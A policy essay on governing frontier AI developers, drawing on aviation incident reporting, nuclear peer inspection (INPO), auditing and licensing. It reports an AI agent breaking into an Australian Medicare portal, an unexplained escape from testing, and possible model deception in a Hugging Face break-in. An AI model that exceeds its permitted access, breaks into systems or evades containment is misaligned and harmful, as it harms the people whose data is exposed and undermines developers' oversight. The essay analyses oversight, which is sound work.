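Suppose AI developers had a system like aviation's, with one body to collect confidential reports and another to investigate serious incidents.

The first chance to report came before the break-in, when the agent tried and failed to get data from the other health agency. Airlines search routine flight recordings for events like this because crews do not notice or report everything. A monitor could have flagged the attempt and stopped the agent, and an engineer could have reported it as a near miss. Nobody acted on the failed attempt, and OpenAI's first known record of the break-in dates from 54 days after it happened.

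A competent company would have telephoned someone on duty at Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, as soon as it knew of the incident. An airline must notify the NTSB of an accident immediately, even if it doesn't yet know the cause. OpenAI took another 29 days to give formal notice, which it attributed to "validating and investigating the facts", according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*. Altman met Australia's deputy prime minister about a week before that notice, as HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties* reports.

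OpenAI emailed the notice to an inbox for security tips from the public. It arrived before dawn on 10 September, and staff did not see it until the following afternoon. Services Australia reported the breach to the national cyber security centre on 15 September, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Agent Hacked Australian Medicare Portal, Says Report*. The prime minister's office heard about the breach nine days after OpenAI's email, so the government was responsible for part of the delay.

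Under FAA rules, OpenAI would probably have lost any protection from penalties. The FAA is lenient with airlines that promptly report their own violations, before it learns of them otherwise, and then fix the cause. A company that waited four weeks after recording a violation would be unlikely to qualify. An individual engineer who learned of the breach on 12 August would have had until 22 August to submit a confidential report.

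OpenAI investigated its own conduct, and the government reviewed its own arrangements. Services Australia, whose portal the agent had entered, helped carry out the government's review, according to Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026). An independent investigator would have collected records from both OpenAI and Services Australia, interviewed staff on both sides and published an account of what went wrong. The government published 18 recommendations in November but withheld the findings, so a health agency in another country can learn what Australia plans to change but not the full reasons.

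Part of OpenAI's response was closer to good practice. The company told Services Australia what the agent had done and offered supporting evidence. It later apologised and set up an Australian task force to help prevent further attacks, according to The Queenslander's *OpenAI apologises for Medicare hack, creates task force* (2026). The government now plans to make companies report such incidents. OpenAI and Anthropic told parliament that they would welcome such a law and acknowledged that they could currently choose whether to notify, according to The Standard's *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach*.

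### Attackers, blame and lawsuits

A public account of a break-in may teach criminals how to repeat it. This is a bigger problem for reports on AI break-ins than for reports on most air accidents, since an explanation of how ice blocked a fuel pipe is little help to someone who wants to attack an aircraft. Aviation treats deliberate attacks separately. The FBI takes the lead if the evidence points to an attack, and US law lets the government withhold details that would endanger security.

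AI developers can repair a flaw before they describe it publicly. OpenAI told the maker of its server software about one flaw on 6 July, seven weeks before publishing its technical report. Other developers can learn many of the lessons, such as stopping all similar tests after an unexplained escape, without details of the attack. But whoever holds the full records would be a tempting target. METR disclosed that attackers stole one of its access keys for public models in 2026 and later probed its infrastructure, though it believes they got no sensitive information.

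Openness can also hurt the companies that practise it. Anthropic eventually searched about 481 million records for signs of similar incidents. A developer that searches so widely will probably find more incidents than one that barely looks, and get worse press as a result. Aviation reduces this unfairness by requiring every operator to report accidents and by removing names from voluntary reports.

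Removing names would work less well for AI because there are only a handful of frontier developers, and a description of an unusual model or test could easily identify one of them. The body that collects reports could combine cases from several companies before publishing them, and share urgent details privately with other developers' safety staff. It could still hide the identity of an engineer who was one of hundreds with access to the same information.

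Fear of lawsuits gives companies another reason to say little. US law keeps the NTSB's conclusions out of trials for damages, although victims can still sue and use much of the factual evidence. A company can therefore cooperate with investigators without giving its opponents an official conclusion to use against it in such a trial. AI developers have no such protection when they publish their own accounts. A cautious lawyer might well have advised OpenAI to leave out what its on-call staff decided on 27 June, which is one of the most useful facts in its report.

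Protection from penalties may excuse negligence. Aviation reduces this risk by protecting only honest mistakes and keeping the violation on record. At an AI company, an engineer who let a test continue because the rules were unclear should be able to explain that decision without losing their job. An executive who ignored repeated requests for clearer rules, or hid an escape, should not be protected in the same way.

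Anthropic described its July review as consistent with a "blameless postmortem culture", in which staff ask what allowed a mistake to happen instead of whom to punish. It also accepted responsibility for the fixes instead of leaving them to Irregular. That is a sensible way to treat engineers and partners, but it doesn't determine what a company owes to the people whose systems its models entered. Australia is considering a similar division, in which companies that report promptly would probably get some protection from penalties, while the worst cases might fall under a new criminal offence of failing to prevent a model's misconduct.

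## Inspection by competitors

A company that investigates its own incidents may overlook faults its staff have grown used to. Peer evaluation, in which experts from other companies in the industry inspect the company's operations, can find some of those faults before they cause harm. American nuclear operators adopted peer evaluation after an accident at one company threatened all of them.

### Three Mile Island

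On 28 March 1979, a relief valve stuck open at one of the two reactors at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, and cooling water escaped. A light in the control room misled the operators into thinking the valve had closed. They believed the reactor held too much water, so they cut back the emergency supply, and about half the core melted. Very little radiation reached the public. Eighteen months earlier, a similar valve had stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, and the operators there had also cut back the emergency water. Davis-Besse was running at low power and came to no serious harm, but nobody warned the staff at Three Mile Island.

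The Three Mile Island accident hurt every nuclear utility. Public support for nuclear power fell from 69% in 1977 to 46% in 1979, according to Akhil Bhardwaj of the University of Bath in *AI giants are one big mistake away from catastrophe* (Live Science, 2026). A presidential commission called for strict federal standards and said the industry should also set and police its own. In December 1979 the utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO).

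*Hostages of Each Other* (Joseph Rees, 1994) draws on well over 100 interviews to explain how the Three Mile Island accident changed the nuclear industry. Before the accident, each utility ran its plants with little interest in the others. Afterwards, the utilities understood that the most careless operator could ruin them all, so each had a reason to let outsiders inspect its plants and to insist that the others do the same.

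### How INPO inspects a plant

The National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling studied INPO in 2010 as a possible model for oil companies. At the time, a team of about 20 people inspected each site every two years. A third were permanent inspectors, a third were on loan from the industry for 18 to 24 months, and a third were working engineers and managers who joined for that one inspection. These engineers and managers could not come from the utility under inspection.

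The team spent two weeks studying data from the plant and then two weeks on site. Inspectors watched the operators handle emergencies in a simulator, followed maintenance jobs and, if the timing allowed, observed a reactor starting up or shutting down. They also looked at the plant's training, its safety culture and how it corrected its own mistakes. INPO discouraged checklists because it wanted judgements about how well people worked, not just proof that they had followed the rules. Writing and reviewing the report took up to two more weeks.

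The utility's chief executive hears the results at an exit meeting. According to INPO's account in the NRC's *Tenth National Report for the Convention on Nuclear Safety* (2026), inspectors often add subjective comments about problems that have not yet affected the plant's performance. An experienced inspector can therefore raise a worry that would never appear in a formal finding. The plant must then say how it will fix each problem, and INPO checks that it has. INPO also shares useful lessons with other plants, without naming the site.

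INPO grades every plant from 1 (the best) to 5. At a yearly conference, its president took the utilities' chief executives into a private room and read out the grade of every site. Anyone whose plant had a 4 had to explain it to the others on the spot. A 5 meant the plant had to shut down, though INPO had last given one in the late 1980s. At the conference dinner, INPO congratulated only the sites with a 1, about 40% of the total. A former nuclear chief compared the honour to an Academy Award.

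INPO has since made its visits less uniform. Full reviews by 18 to 25 people now alternate with smaller visits, roughly two years apart, and weaker plants get larger teams. Between visits, INPO's staff watch each plant's data for early signs of decline. About 650 people from the industry were due to join its teams for short assignments in 2025. They take useful ideas from the plants they visit back to their own employers.

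### What gives the grades force

INPO can put financial pressure on operators as well as embarrass their chief executives in front of 25 peers. Nuclear operators insure their plants against damage through a company they own together, Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited. It charges less for plants with good grades, and requires operators either to belong to INPO or to arrange equally good oversight. When the oil spill commission reported, no operator had ever tried the alternative. If one had left INPO, the insurer's board would have quickly discussed dropping it.

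The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) backs both of them. The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) expects utilities to report their own violations of federal rules, and makes sure the NRC learns of any they don't report. INPO can also take a dispute to a utility's board or suspend the utility's membership.

In December 1984, INPO's peer inspectors began reporting serious problems at Philadelphia Electric's Peach Bottom plant, including employees sleeping on the job. INPO tried to persuade the company to fix them through letters, meetings and more inspections, but the plant did not improve enough, and the NRC ordered a shutdown in March 1987. A panel of industry experts convened by INPO condemned the company's plan for restarting the plant, and several top executives lost their jobs. Trout writes that INPO arranged the removal of the company's leaders by leaking damaging information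 to the NRC.

Operators elsewhere have a weaker version of this system. After Chernobyl, they founded the World Association of Nuclear Operators (WANO) in 1989. INPO runs WANO's Atlanta centre, which works with plants in countries including Canada, Romania, South Africa and the United Arab Emirates (Gallier, 2026, *Jeff Place on INPO's strategy for industry growth*). WANO reviews new reactors before they start up (WANO, 2025, *Pre-Operational Safety Reviews*). But no worldwide regulator can enforce WANO's advice, and Tokyo Electric was a member when three of its reactors at Fukushima melted down in 2011.

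### How much credit INPO deserves

A typical American reactor produced about 63% of its maximum annual output in the 1980s and about 91% by 2010, according to figures INPO's president gave the oil spill commission, reported in World Nuclear News' *Nuclear the example for safety culture*. Automatic shutdowns fell from about seven a year to none at the average reactor, and workers' routine radiation exposure fell to a sixth of its earlier level. INPO says the median plant was above 93% on a similar measure of output at the end of 2024. Automatic shutdowns rose in late 2023 and early 2024, after two years of record lows.

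INPO doesn't deserve all the credit for this improvement. The NRC also changed its methods after 1979. Its old report cards had given Three Mile Island Bs, as the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Reactor Oversight Process* notes. Utilities had a financial reason to improve too. A 1,000-megawatt reactor running at 91% of capacity instead of 63% has about 2.5 million more megawatt-hours to sell each year, enough for more than 200,000 American homes. Every US operator belongs to INPO, so there are no US non-members to compare with members.

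The lack of another meltdown is weak evidence that INPO's inspections work. POGO's *Who the Hell is Regulating Who?* (1996), by a group that investigates government failures, quotes an NRC commissioner who said in 1985 that the agency put the chance of another severe accident within 20 years at about 50%. Even if that risk had never fallen, the country would have had a one in four chance of getting through 40 years without one. INPO's inspections also failed to prevent the near disaster at Davis-Besse in 2002, where the reactor lid had corroded.

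Simpson, Ortega and Trager (2025) are more confident. In *Voluntary Industry Initiatives in Frontier AI Governance*, they consider industry groups key to better safety in nuclear power and aviation, and recommend that AI companies and regulators learn from those groups. Rees also thought INPO had transformed the nuclear industry. What happened at Peach Bottom supports this view, because INPO identified bad management there early and helped to remove it. INPO probably deserves much of the credit for better daily operation, but its effect on the risk of a meltdown is harder to establish.

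### How airlines share safety work

Airlines compete much harder than utilities, but they also cooperate on safety. In 1996, the crashes of a TWA jet and a ValuJet jet killed 340 people. In January 1997, the airlines' trade association, Boeing and a pilots' union set up a joint safety team, according to Bozin's *Commercial Aviation Safety Team*. A White House commission soon called for an 80% cut in accidents within ten years, according to AVweb's *Some Say FAA Safety Goals Achieved*.

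The industry then joined with the government in the Commercial Aviation Safety Team. Its members study accidents and shared flight data, agree on the measures most likely to save lives, and adopt them voluntarily. One early measure was equipment that warns pilots when they are flying towards high ground. The team does not grade airlines, but government inspectors check whether each airline has considered the risks the team identified, and can more closely watch airlines that have not.

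The risk of death on US commercial flights fell 83% between 1998 and 2008, according to the FAA's *Out Front on Airline Safety*. NHTSA (2016), the US road safety agency, attributes the fall to the team's work together with new aircraft, regulations and other activities. Werfelman (2024), in *Steady Improvement*, reports that the worldwide risk to passengers has roughly halved every decade for five decades. If US risk had followed that trend, it would have fallen by about 50% over the same period instead of 83%. The team's work may explain part of the difference.

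### Chemical companies that graded themselves

In 1984 a leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. The share of Americans with a favourable opinion of the chemical industry fell from 30% in 1980 to 14% in 1990. The industry's US trade association responded in 1989 with a programme called Responsible Care, which contained more than 100 management practices. It set no targets for cutting pollution, so a member could technically meet the waste-reduction requirement by using less office paper. Members assessed their own progress. The association could expel members but had never expelled one for failing to meet the programme's requirements.

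King and Lenox, in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), examined 3,606 chemical plants belonging to about 1,500 firms from 1987 to 1996. They weighted each plant's emissions by toxicity and compared them with the emissions expected from a plant of its size and type. Members of Responsible Care, the industry's self-regulation programme, tended to pollute more than similar firms when the programme began, and in the main analysis they then improved more slowly than non-members.

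The study found no evidence that Responsible Care made members improve faster, and some evidence that they improved more slowly. The second finding is uncertain because the effect was no longer statistically significant when King and Lenox controlled for fixed differences between firms. However, that test relied only on the few firms that joined or left during the period, so it might easily have missed a real effect. Another reason for doubt is that members may have reported their emissions more honestly than non-members, which could have made their improvement look slower.

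King and Lenox suggest that membership acted as a smoke screen, letting a dirty company look like the others and escape some public pressure. The members shared a reputation, which an association can protect through public relations without cleaning up the pollution. The industry's total toxic emissions fell by nearly half over the period, but non-members contributed at least their share of the reduction.

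### Whether AI developers meet the conditions

Rees partly attributed INPO's success to the small number of utilities, the limited competition between them, and the presence of the NRC, which he called a "regulatory gorilla in the closet". King and Lenox concluded that self-regulation probably also needs well-informed outsiders who can detect poor performance and punish it.

AI developers share a reputation to some extent, as Anthropic has warned its investors. But an AI customer can change supplier in an afternoon, whereas a household in Pennsylvania could not switch to another utility after Three Mile Island. One AI company's accident may therefore bring its rivals new business as well as suspicion.

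There are few enough frontier AI developers for them to inspect one another. The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) has 22 members, which is more than the number of frontier developers. Getting every developer to join would be harder, because Chinese companies are unlikely to admit American inspectors and an American insurer has no leverage over them.

Expert inspectors would be expensive but affordable. INPO matches industry salaries, which lets it hire people who understand what they inspect. Frontier models change too fast for a visit every two years, so suppose a similar body inspected six developers twice a year with teams of 20. It would need about 36 regular inspectors and 80 visiting peers if each regular inspector did four or five inspections a year, as INPO's did. INPO's whole budget is about $110 million. Even several times that amount would be a small expense for the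 six companies.

It is less clear what the inspectors should look for. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026) points out that AI abilities change quickly and that people disagree more about what to measure in AI than about airworthiness standards. Inspectors could start with questions that have clearer answers, such as whether a test environment is sealed, who can copy the weights and what staff do when an alarm sounds at night.

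AI companies receive no such grades, so they face no real penalties for bad ones. No mutual insurer charges them more, and no group of chief executives hears the results. Regulation is also much weaker, since an AI developer needs no operating licence that an agency could suspend. Critics complained that even the NRC relied on the industry too much. POGO quotes an NRC official who said in 1987 that the agency had "essentially left it to the nuclear industry to regulate itself".

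AI companies also compete far more directly than utilities did in 1979, when most had a local monopoly and state officials set their prices. Some utilities have since begun to compete, and INPO has survived. Airlines show that fierce rivals can cooperate when the information they share is worth little to a competitor, such as the fact that two runways look alike. But an AI developer could gain a great deal from seeing how a rival trains its models.

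### What the Frontier Model Forum does

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum in 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined the following year. According to its *Annual Report FY24 FY25* (2025), the forum has published technical reports on frontier safety frameworks and helped allocate more than $10 million for research, including a test of how well models can help with laboratory work on viruses. Its working groups cover biology, cyberattacks, nuclear risks, AI security and safety frameworks.

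The Frontier Model Forum's closest equivalent to INPO is a March 2025 agreement to exchange safety information. According to the Forum's *FMF Information Sharing*, members can tell one another about flaws such as new jailbreaks, threats such as particular attackers, and dangerous abilities they find in their models. Ghaffary and Eastland (2026) reported in April that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were using the Forum to share information about Chinese companies that copy their models' abilities through distillation. This shows that fierce rivals will cooperate, at least against a common threat to their profits.

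None of the Forum's listed programmes inspects or grades members. *Beyond Training* (2026) uses the Forum as an example of self-regulation that rests on reputation, contracts and pressure between companies, with no independent body to certify what members claim. In a May brief, the Frontier Model Forum (2026) warns against confusing information exchange with formal incident reporting, and treats briefings to governments as voluntary. The Forum is therefore more like the airlines' safety team than like INPO, but no government inspector follows up on what its members learn. If it also lacks a way to expose poor performers, it could provide the same smoke screen as Responsible Care.

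The oil industry's trade association, the American Petroleum Institute, both wrote safety standards and lobbied against regulation. An industry representative told the oil spill commission that the standards had come to reflect the "lowest common denominator". The commission wanted a safety body separate from the institute, but in 2011 the companies put the new body inside it. INPO, by contrast, does no lobbying. The Forum publishes comments on policy, and its director testified to Congress in June 2026. That is a reasonable way to offer expertise, but an inspectorate would be more credible if it left policy work to someone else.

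### An INPO for AI

In October 2026, Bhardwaj argued that AI companies had become hostages of one another, as nuclear utilities had. He proposed that they test each other's frontier models before deployment, share safety information securely, agree on abilities no model should have, and let independent outsiders check compliance. Governments would enforce the system if companies did not. According to Bhardwaj, Elon Musk has suggested peer review before companies release advanced models, and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind has proposed a standards body like the one that oversees American stockbrokers.

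Testing before public release would come too late to prevent harm from internal deployment, including break-ins like those of 2026. Peers could instead inspect a developer's containment and monitoring before staff begin to train or use a much more capable model, much as WANO reviews plants before start-up. Bhardwaj's proposal also relies on companies fearing a shared disaster, but utilities felt that fear only after a disaster had happened. AI companies have had alarming incidents, but none that reduced public support for the whole industry by a third.

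Bhardwaj concedes that such a body could become a cartel or a public-relations exercise. US competition law generally forbids rivals from agreeing to restrict output. If the leading developers jointly delayed their models, or refused to deal with a company that failed an inspection, a court might find that they broke the law. They could also write standards that a smaller competitor could not afford to meet. Exchanging security warnings carries much less legal risk. In 2014 the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission said that properly designed sharing of information about cyber threats was unlikely to raise antitrust concerns. Inspectors could likewise report their findings and leave any penalty to a regulator or an insurer.

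Protecting trade secrets is harder. An OpenAI engineer who spent two weeks inside Anthropic might learn a training method worth billions of dollars and take that knowledge back to OpenAI. The inspection body could use permanent staff for the most sensitive areas and keep visiting peers away from research. Its files would still attract spies, as would any central collection of incident records.

INPO also hides its grades from the public, because it thinks plant staff speak more frankly in private. The Union of Concerned Scientists has questioned whether inspectors paid by the industry can be impartial. People who live near a plant cannot read INPO's reports, but they can read the NRC's separate ratings of every reactor. If AI developers graded each other in secret, the public would have no comparable ratings to check those grades against.

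## Auditors, regulators and the state

No US agency publishes ratings of AI developers as the Nuclear Regulatory Commission does for reactors. Independent auditors could do part of that job by examining a company's private records and publishing their conclusions. A regulator could go further and bar a company from operating until it had shown it was fit to do so.

### What an AI auditor would examine

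*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes that outside experts verify developers' safety and security claims and compare the developers' practices with relevant standards. Several contributors work for organisations that could carry out such audits, so they have a stake in the proposal.

Some proposals would have auditors examine the whole company, because an accurate assessment of one model can still mislead. A company may control its public product well while its staff use a stronger internal model with wider permissions. An engineer may loosen a filter the week after the audit. A company may guard its public service well but leave the servers that hold its models' weights exposed. Auditors would therefore interview staff and see records of how the company uses its computing power, minutes of release decisions, incident reports, and versions of its models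 without safeguards.

Brundage and colleagues define four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which describe how much confidence an audit's conclusion deserves.

| Level | Time and rough cost | What auditors see | What they could establish | What they could miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Weeks to a few months, $300,000–600,000 | Several versions of one system, with filters on and off, and some private documents | Standard tests revealed no dangerous ability | Abilities that take skill to draw out, and anything the company hides |
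| AAL-2 | Months, $1 million or more | Some model internals, samples of training logs, safety cases and decision records | The company ran its tests as described and followed its release rules in the cases examined | Problems outside the sample, secret training runs and skilled fraud |
| AAL-3 | Several years, several million dollars a year | Everything, with continuous monitoring | There was no undisclosed training run above an agreed size | Tampering with the monitoring itself |
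| AAL-4 | Continuous, also several million dollars a year | Tamper-evident records, hardware checks and surprise inspections | The company complied even if it was trying to cheat | Entirely new ways to cheat |

They recommend AAL-1 for all frontier developers and AAL-2 soon for the most advanced developers. In January they thought AAL-3 might be feasible by early 2027 and AAL-4 by late 2027, if heavy investment began soon. AAL-4 is meant for purposes such as verifying an agreement between the United States and China, where neither side would take the other's word.

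An auditor who works from samples can easily miss rare violations. Suppose a company made 200 release decisions in a year and skipped a required check in four of them. An auditor who examines 20 decisions at random has about a 65% chance of seeing none of the four. If the auditor examines 100, the chance falls to 6%. These probabilities don't apply if the company chooses which files to show.

Even a good audit goes out of date, so Brundage and colleagues want each certificate to list the conditions it depends on, such as the model version and safety settings, and to expire when one of them changes. A yearly review is enough for governance, which changes slowly, but a model's public behaviour needs automatic monitoring.

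### Who pays the auditor

In 2000 the accounting firm Arthur Andersen earned $25 million for auditing the energy company Enron and $27 million for other work there. Enron's accounts were fraudulent, and it collapsed the next year. Congress responded by creating the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which inspects and disciplines auditors.

Brundage and colleagues propose a similar body for AI that could withdraw an auditor's accreditation. Lead auditors could not own shares in the company they examine, and people who moved between a developer and an auditor would observe a cooling-off period. Auditing firms would keep consulting strictly separate from auditing. Payment could not depend on the findings, but an auditor who hopes for next year's contract would still have a reason to be lenient. The proposal therefore requires that someone other than the company pay AAL-3 auditors.

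The small number of developers makes it harder for auditors to be independent. Rules in other industries often treat a client as a threat to an auditor's independence if it provides more than 10% or 15% of the auditor's revenue. A firm that audited only six frontier developers, for equal fees, would get about 17% from each. It would need other customers, or a common fund that paid the fees and assigned the auditors.

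### Evaluators inside Anthropic

In October 2026, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that it had begun giving a METR team access similar to an employee's. It was also working with SecureBio, which specialises in biological threats, and the consulting firm Accenture. Anthropic argued that it could not publish everything relevant to safety, so it would show private evidence to outsiders who could publish reasoned conclusions.

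In its first large review under deep access, from 12 August to 29 October, METR examined how much AI was accelerating AI research. According to a German translation of METR's summary in uncutnews.ch's *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*, METR could publish its overall conclusions freely, but Anthropic removed much of the evidence METR had found most informative because it might help other developers. METR conceded that the public would have to rely on its judgement far more than was ideal.

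thezvi praised Anthropic and OpenAI for promising such access but thought neither had fully delivered it, since even a well-meaning company has trade secrets to protect. A second auditor could examine the removed evidence and say whether it supported METR's conclusions. Brundage and colleagues suggest giving full reports to the company's board and sometimes to regulators, who would then know more than the public does.

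Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, supports outside auditors as one way of controlling the pace of AI development. His *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) responds to OpenAI's proposal for limits based partly on how well a model predicts text. According to IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*, Kaplan showed that this measure would have restricted OpenAI's GPT-4.5 before o3, although o3 was more capable. He preferred a combination of measures, including outside auditors who work on the company's premises and tests of whether a model can evade monitoring. Such auditors could also see changes that no single score captures. But Anthropic controls their access, and a developer that dislikes their findings can decline to renew it.

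### Grades based on public evidence

Outsiders can also grade companies without an invitation. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), published in July, graded nine companies on 37 indicators in six areas. Seven independent experts gave grades from A to F in the areas they knew best, and the institute averaged the grades.

| Developer | Overall (out of 4.3) | Risk assessment | Safety frameworks | Governance | Existential safety |
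|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ (2.66) | C+ | B- | B | D+ |
| OpenAI | C (2.28) | C+ | C+ | C | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | C (2.01) | C+ | C | C- | D |
| Meta | D+ (1.32) | D+ | C- | D+ | F |
| Z.ai | D- (0.88) | F | D- | F | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- (0.87) | F | D- | D- | F |
| xAI | F (0.65) | D- | D | F | F |
| DeepSeek | F (0.47) | F | F | F | F |
| Mistral | F (0.33) | F | F | F | F |

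Existential safety, which covers plans to prevent AI from causing human extinction or a similar catastrophe, was the weakest area. The reviewers criticised Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta for weakening earlier promises to pause. They advised OpenAI to stop its leaders from overriding its internal safety advisers, and said it was unclear who at Google DeepMind could halt a release independently of executives.

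The Future of Life Institute's index cannot grade how well a company protects its weights, because companies rarely disclose this. The institute also had to assume that official statements were true. Only five companies answered its survey. A secretive company may score worse than an equally careless one that publishes more. The evidence ends on 3 June 2026, before the attack on Hugging Face became public. Some indicators measure agreement with the institute, including whether a company answered the survey and whether it endorsed a 2025 statement against superintelligence that the institute organised. The broad gap between the top three companies and the rest is more informative than the difference between second and third place.

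### How nuclear regulators license a plant

An AI company can keep operating after a poor grade, but a nuclear operator needs a licence to run a reactor. In the United States, the applicant must show that the design is safe and that the organisation has the staff, money, training and emergency plans to run it. Staff at the Nuclear Regulatory Commission check the applicant's safety analysis and ask for more evidence. An independent committee of experts also reviews reactor applications, and people with a stake in the outcome can request a hearing.

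The licence also limits what the operator may do afterwards. If a plant exceeds certain operating limits, the operator must correct the fault within a fixed time or shut the plant down. The operator may change equipment without permission only if its analysis shows, among other things, that the change would increase the chance of an accident only minimally, if at all. NRC inspectors work permanently at every site. Every three years the agency stages a mock attack on the plant to test whether the guards can protect it.

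An AI regulator could use the same approach. A developer would need a licence before it trained a model above some level of capability, and would have to show that its security and management were good enough for that model. Hired attackers would test its defences. The developer could make small changes based on its own analysis, but would need permission for any change that gave a model much wider access to the internet or to its own training code.

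Speed is the main difficulty in licensing AI. Southern Company applied in March 2008 for a licence for two new reactors at the Vogtle plant in Georgia and received it in February 2012. In four years, an AI model would be replaced several times. Licensing the company for a year or two, with quick checks of each new model, would be faster than a full review every time. This approach would still need a regulator with enough experts to question the company's evidence, and that expertise is scarce outside AI companies.

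### What happens when a regulator depends on the company

The FAA has long relied on manufacturers' own engineers to do much of its certification work. When Boeing developed the 737 MAX, about 1,500 of its employees were authorised to act for the FAA, and an FAA office of fewer than 50 people oversaw them.

The aircraft had new software, called MCAS, that could push its nose down automatically based on readings from a single sensor. Boeing did not rate an unwanted activation as catastrophic, partly because it assumed that pilots would recognise the problem and respond within seconds. During development, Boeing made the software about four times as powerful at low speeds, but key FAA officials did not know about the change. The pilots' manual did not cover the software.

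In October 2018, a faulty sensor reading set off MCAS on a Lion Air flight, which crashed and killed 189 people. The FAA then estimated that the fleet could suffer about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime without a software fix, but let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on one. In March 2019, an Ethiopian Airlines crash killed another 157 people. Boeing later admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived the FAA about MCAS, though a jury acquitted one of them of fraud.

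Delegation gave the FAA far more engineers than it could have hired, but the agency also handed Boeing much of the judgement about the most dangerous new feature on the 737 MAX. In a 2016 Boeing survey, 39% of the responding employees who did certification work reported undue pressure. Congress tightened the system in 2020, giving the FAA the power to approve the people who act for it and banning interference with their work. An AI regulator would be more tempted to delegate, because developers know far more about their models than any agency does. It could let company staff run routine tests but have its own experts assess new and dangerous features.

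Japan's nuclear regulators knew more about the danger at Fukushima, but still did too little. In 2008 the operator, Tokyo Electric, calculated that a tsunami of more than 15 metres could hit the site, which was protected against waves of about six metres. It did not build higher defences, and it did not give the regulator the figure until 7 March 2011. Four days later, waves of about 14 metres flooded the plant, cut off almost all its power and led to three meltdowns.

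An independent commission appointed by Japan's parliament called the 2011 Fukushima nuclear accident "a profoundly manmade disaster" in 2012. The main regulator belonged to the ministry that promoted nuclear power. In the 1990s, when a safety panel considered whether plants should prepare for a long loss of power, officials asked the utilities to draft the reasons for not requiring such preparation. The commission concluded that the industry had captured its regulators, meaning that the agencies protected the companies they were supposed to control. Japan replaced the regulator in 2012 with a more independent one.

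At Fukushima, the regulator needed the operator's calculations and the will to act on them, as well as formal independence. An AI licensing regulator could also lack that will if its officials hoped to work for developers later, or if their government regarded a fast-moving AI industry as a national goal. Publishing the reasons for the regulator's decisions would make regulatory capture easier to spot.

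### What the law requires in December 2026

No jurisdiction licenses frontier developers in this way by statute. California, New York and the European Union instead require companies to describe how they manage serious risks, follow those descriptions and report certain incidents.

| | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act | EU AI Act and code of practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | January 2026 | January 2027 | Duties since August 2025, fines since August 2026 |
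| Companies with the main duties | Those that train models with more than 10²⁶ operations and have yearly revenue above $500 million | Much the same | Providers of models presumed to pose "systemic risk", above 10²⁵ operations |
| Security | Publish how they protect unreleased weights | Much the same | Protect the model and its physical infrastructure adequately |
| Internal governance | Publish how they make sure staff follow the framework, and assess risks from internal use | Much the same | Under the code, assign responsibility for each serious risk, with oversight by senior management |
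| Incident reports | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger | Within 72 hours | Under the code, within 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
| Whistleblowers | Protection for staff who work on serious risks, and an anonymous internal channel | The state's general whistleblower law | The EU's general whistleblower law |
| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

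New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 on condition that the legislature amend it to resemble California's law, which it did in 2026. An office in the state's financial regulator will oversee it. The Future of Life Institute lists an Illinois law, SB 315, among the state laws in force or due to take effect. The EU has agreed to delay many of its rules for high-risk uses of AI, but not those for general-purpose models. Models on sale before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. Signing the EU's code of practice is voluntary, and Meta refused, but the EU's AI Act still binds companies that don't sign.

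The security rules are the weakest part of the American laws. California makes a company describe its defences but sets no minimum, so a company can comply by publishing a modest plan and following it. The EU code comes closer to a standard, because signatories must plan for insiders and non-state hackers. Neither California's law nor the EU code requires the SL4 or SL5 protection that would stop a capable government.

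California's definition of a reportable incident is also narrow. Theft of model weights or loss of control of a model counts only if it leads to death or injury. The break-in at Hugging Face hurt nobody physically, so it would probably count only if the models had deceived OpenAI in a way that showed a much greater risk of catastrophe. The EU code calls for companies to report serious cybersecurity breaches, including theft of weights, within five days, even if nobody is hurt.

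SB 53 protects whistleblowers whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical incidents. An engineer on another team who finds a problem may have to rely on California's general law, which protects employees who report suspected violations of the law, but much dangerous conduct at an AI company is legal. SB 53 also requires large developers to give the safety employees it covers a way to report anonymously inside the company, update them monthly on what the company has done in response, and brief directors on the reports at least quarterly.

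A threshold based on computing power is easy to check but can miss capable models. According to IT之家, Kaplan disclosed that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026 used less than 10²⁶ operations, and many used far less. If California counts operations the same way, those models are not "frontier models" under SB 53, though Anthropic would still have duties for any larger model. The EU's threshold is ten times lower, and officials can also designate a model below it as a systemic risk. California requires a yearly review of its definitions from 2027.

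The maximum fines differ even more. For a developer with $50 billion in yearly revenue, the EU maximum would be $1.5 billion. California's maximum for one violation would be $1 million, or about 11 minutes of revenue.

### Licensing by letter

The US government has acquired some power over releases without a licensing law. In a June 2026 executive order, President Trump told a group led by the National Security Agency to write a framework for testing models up to 30 days before release. De Mooy (2026), in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, notes that the White House decided to keep the framework secret. The order calls the framework voluntary, and *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight*, from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, points to a clause stating that nothing in the order authorises mandatory licensing. Just Security adds that the president could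 not have created a licensing system without authority from Congress.

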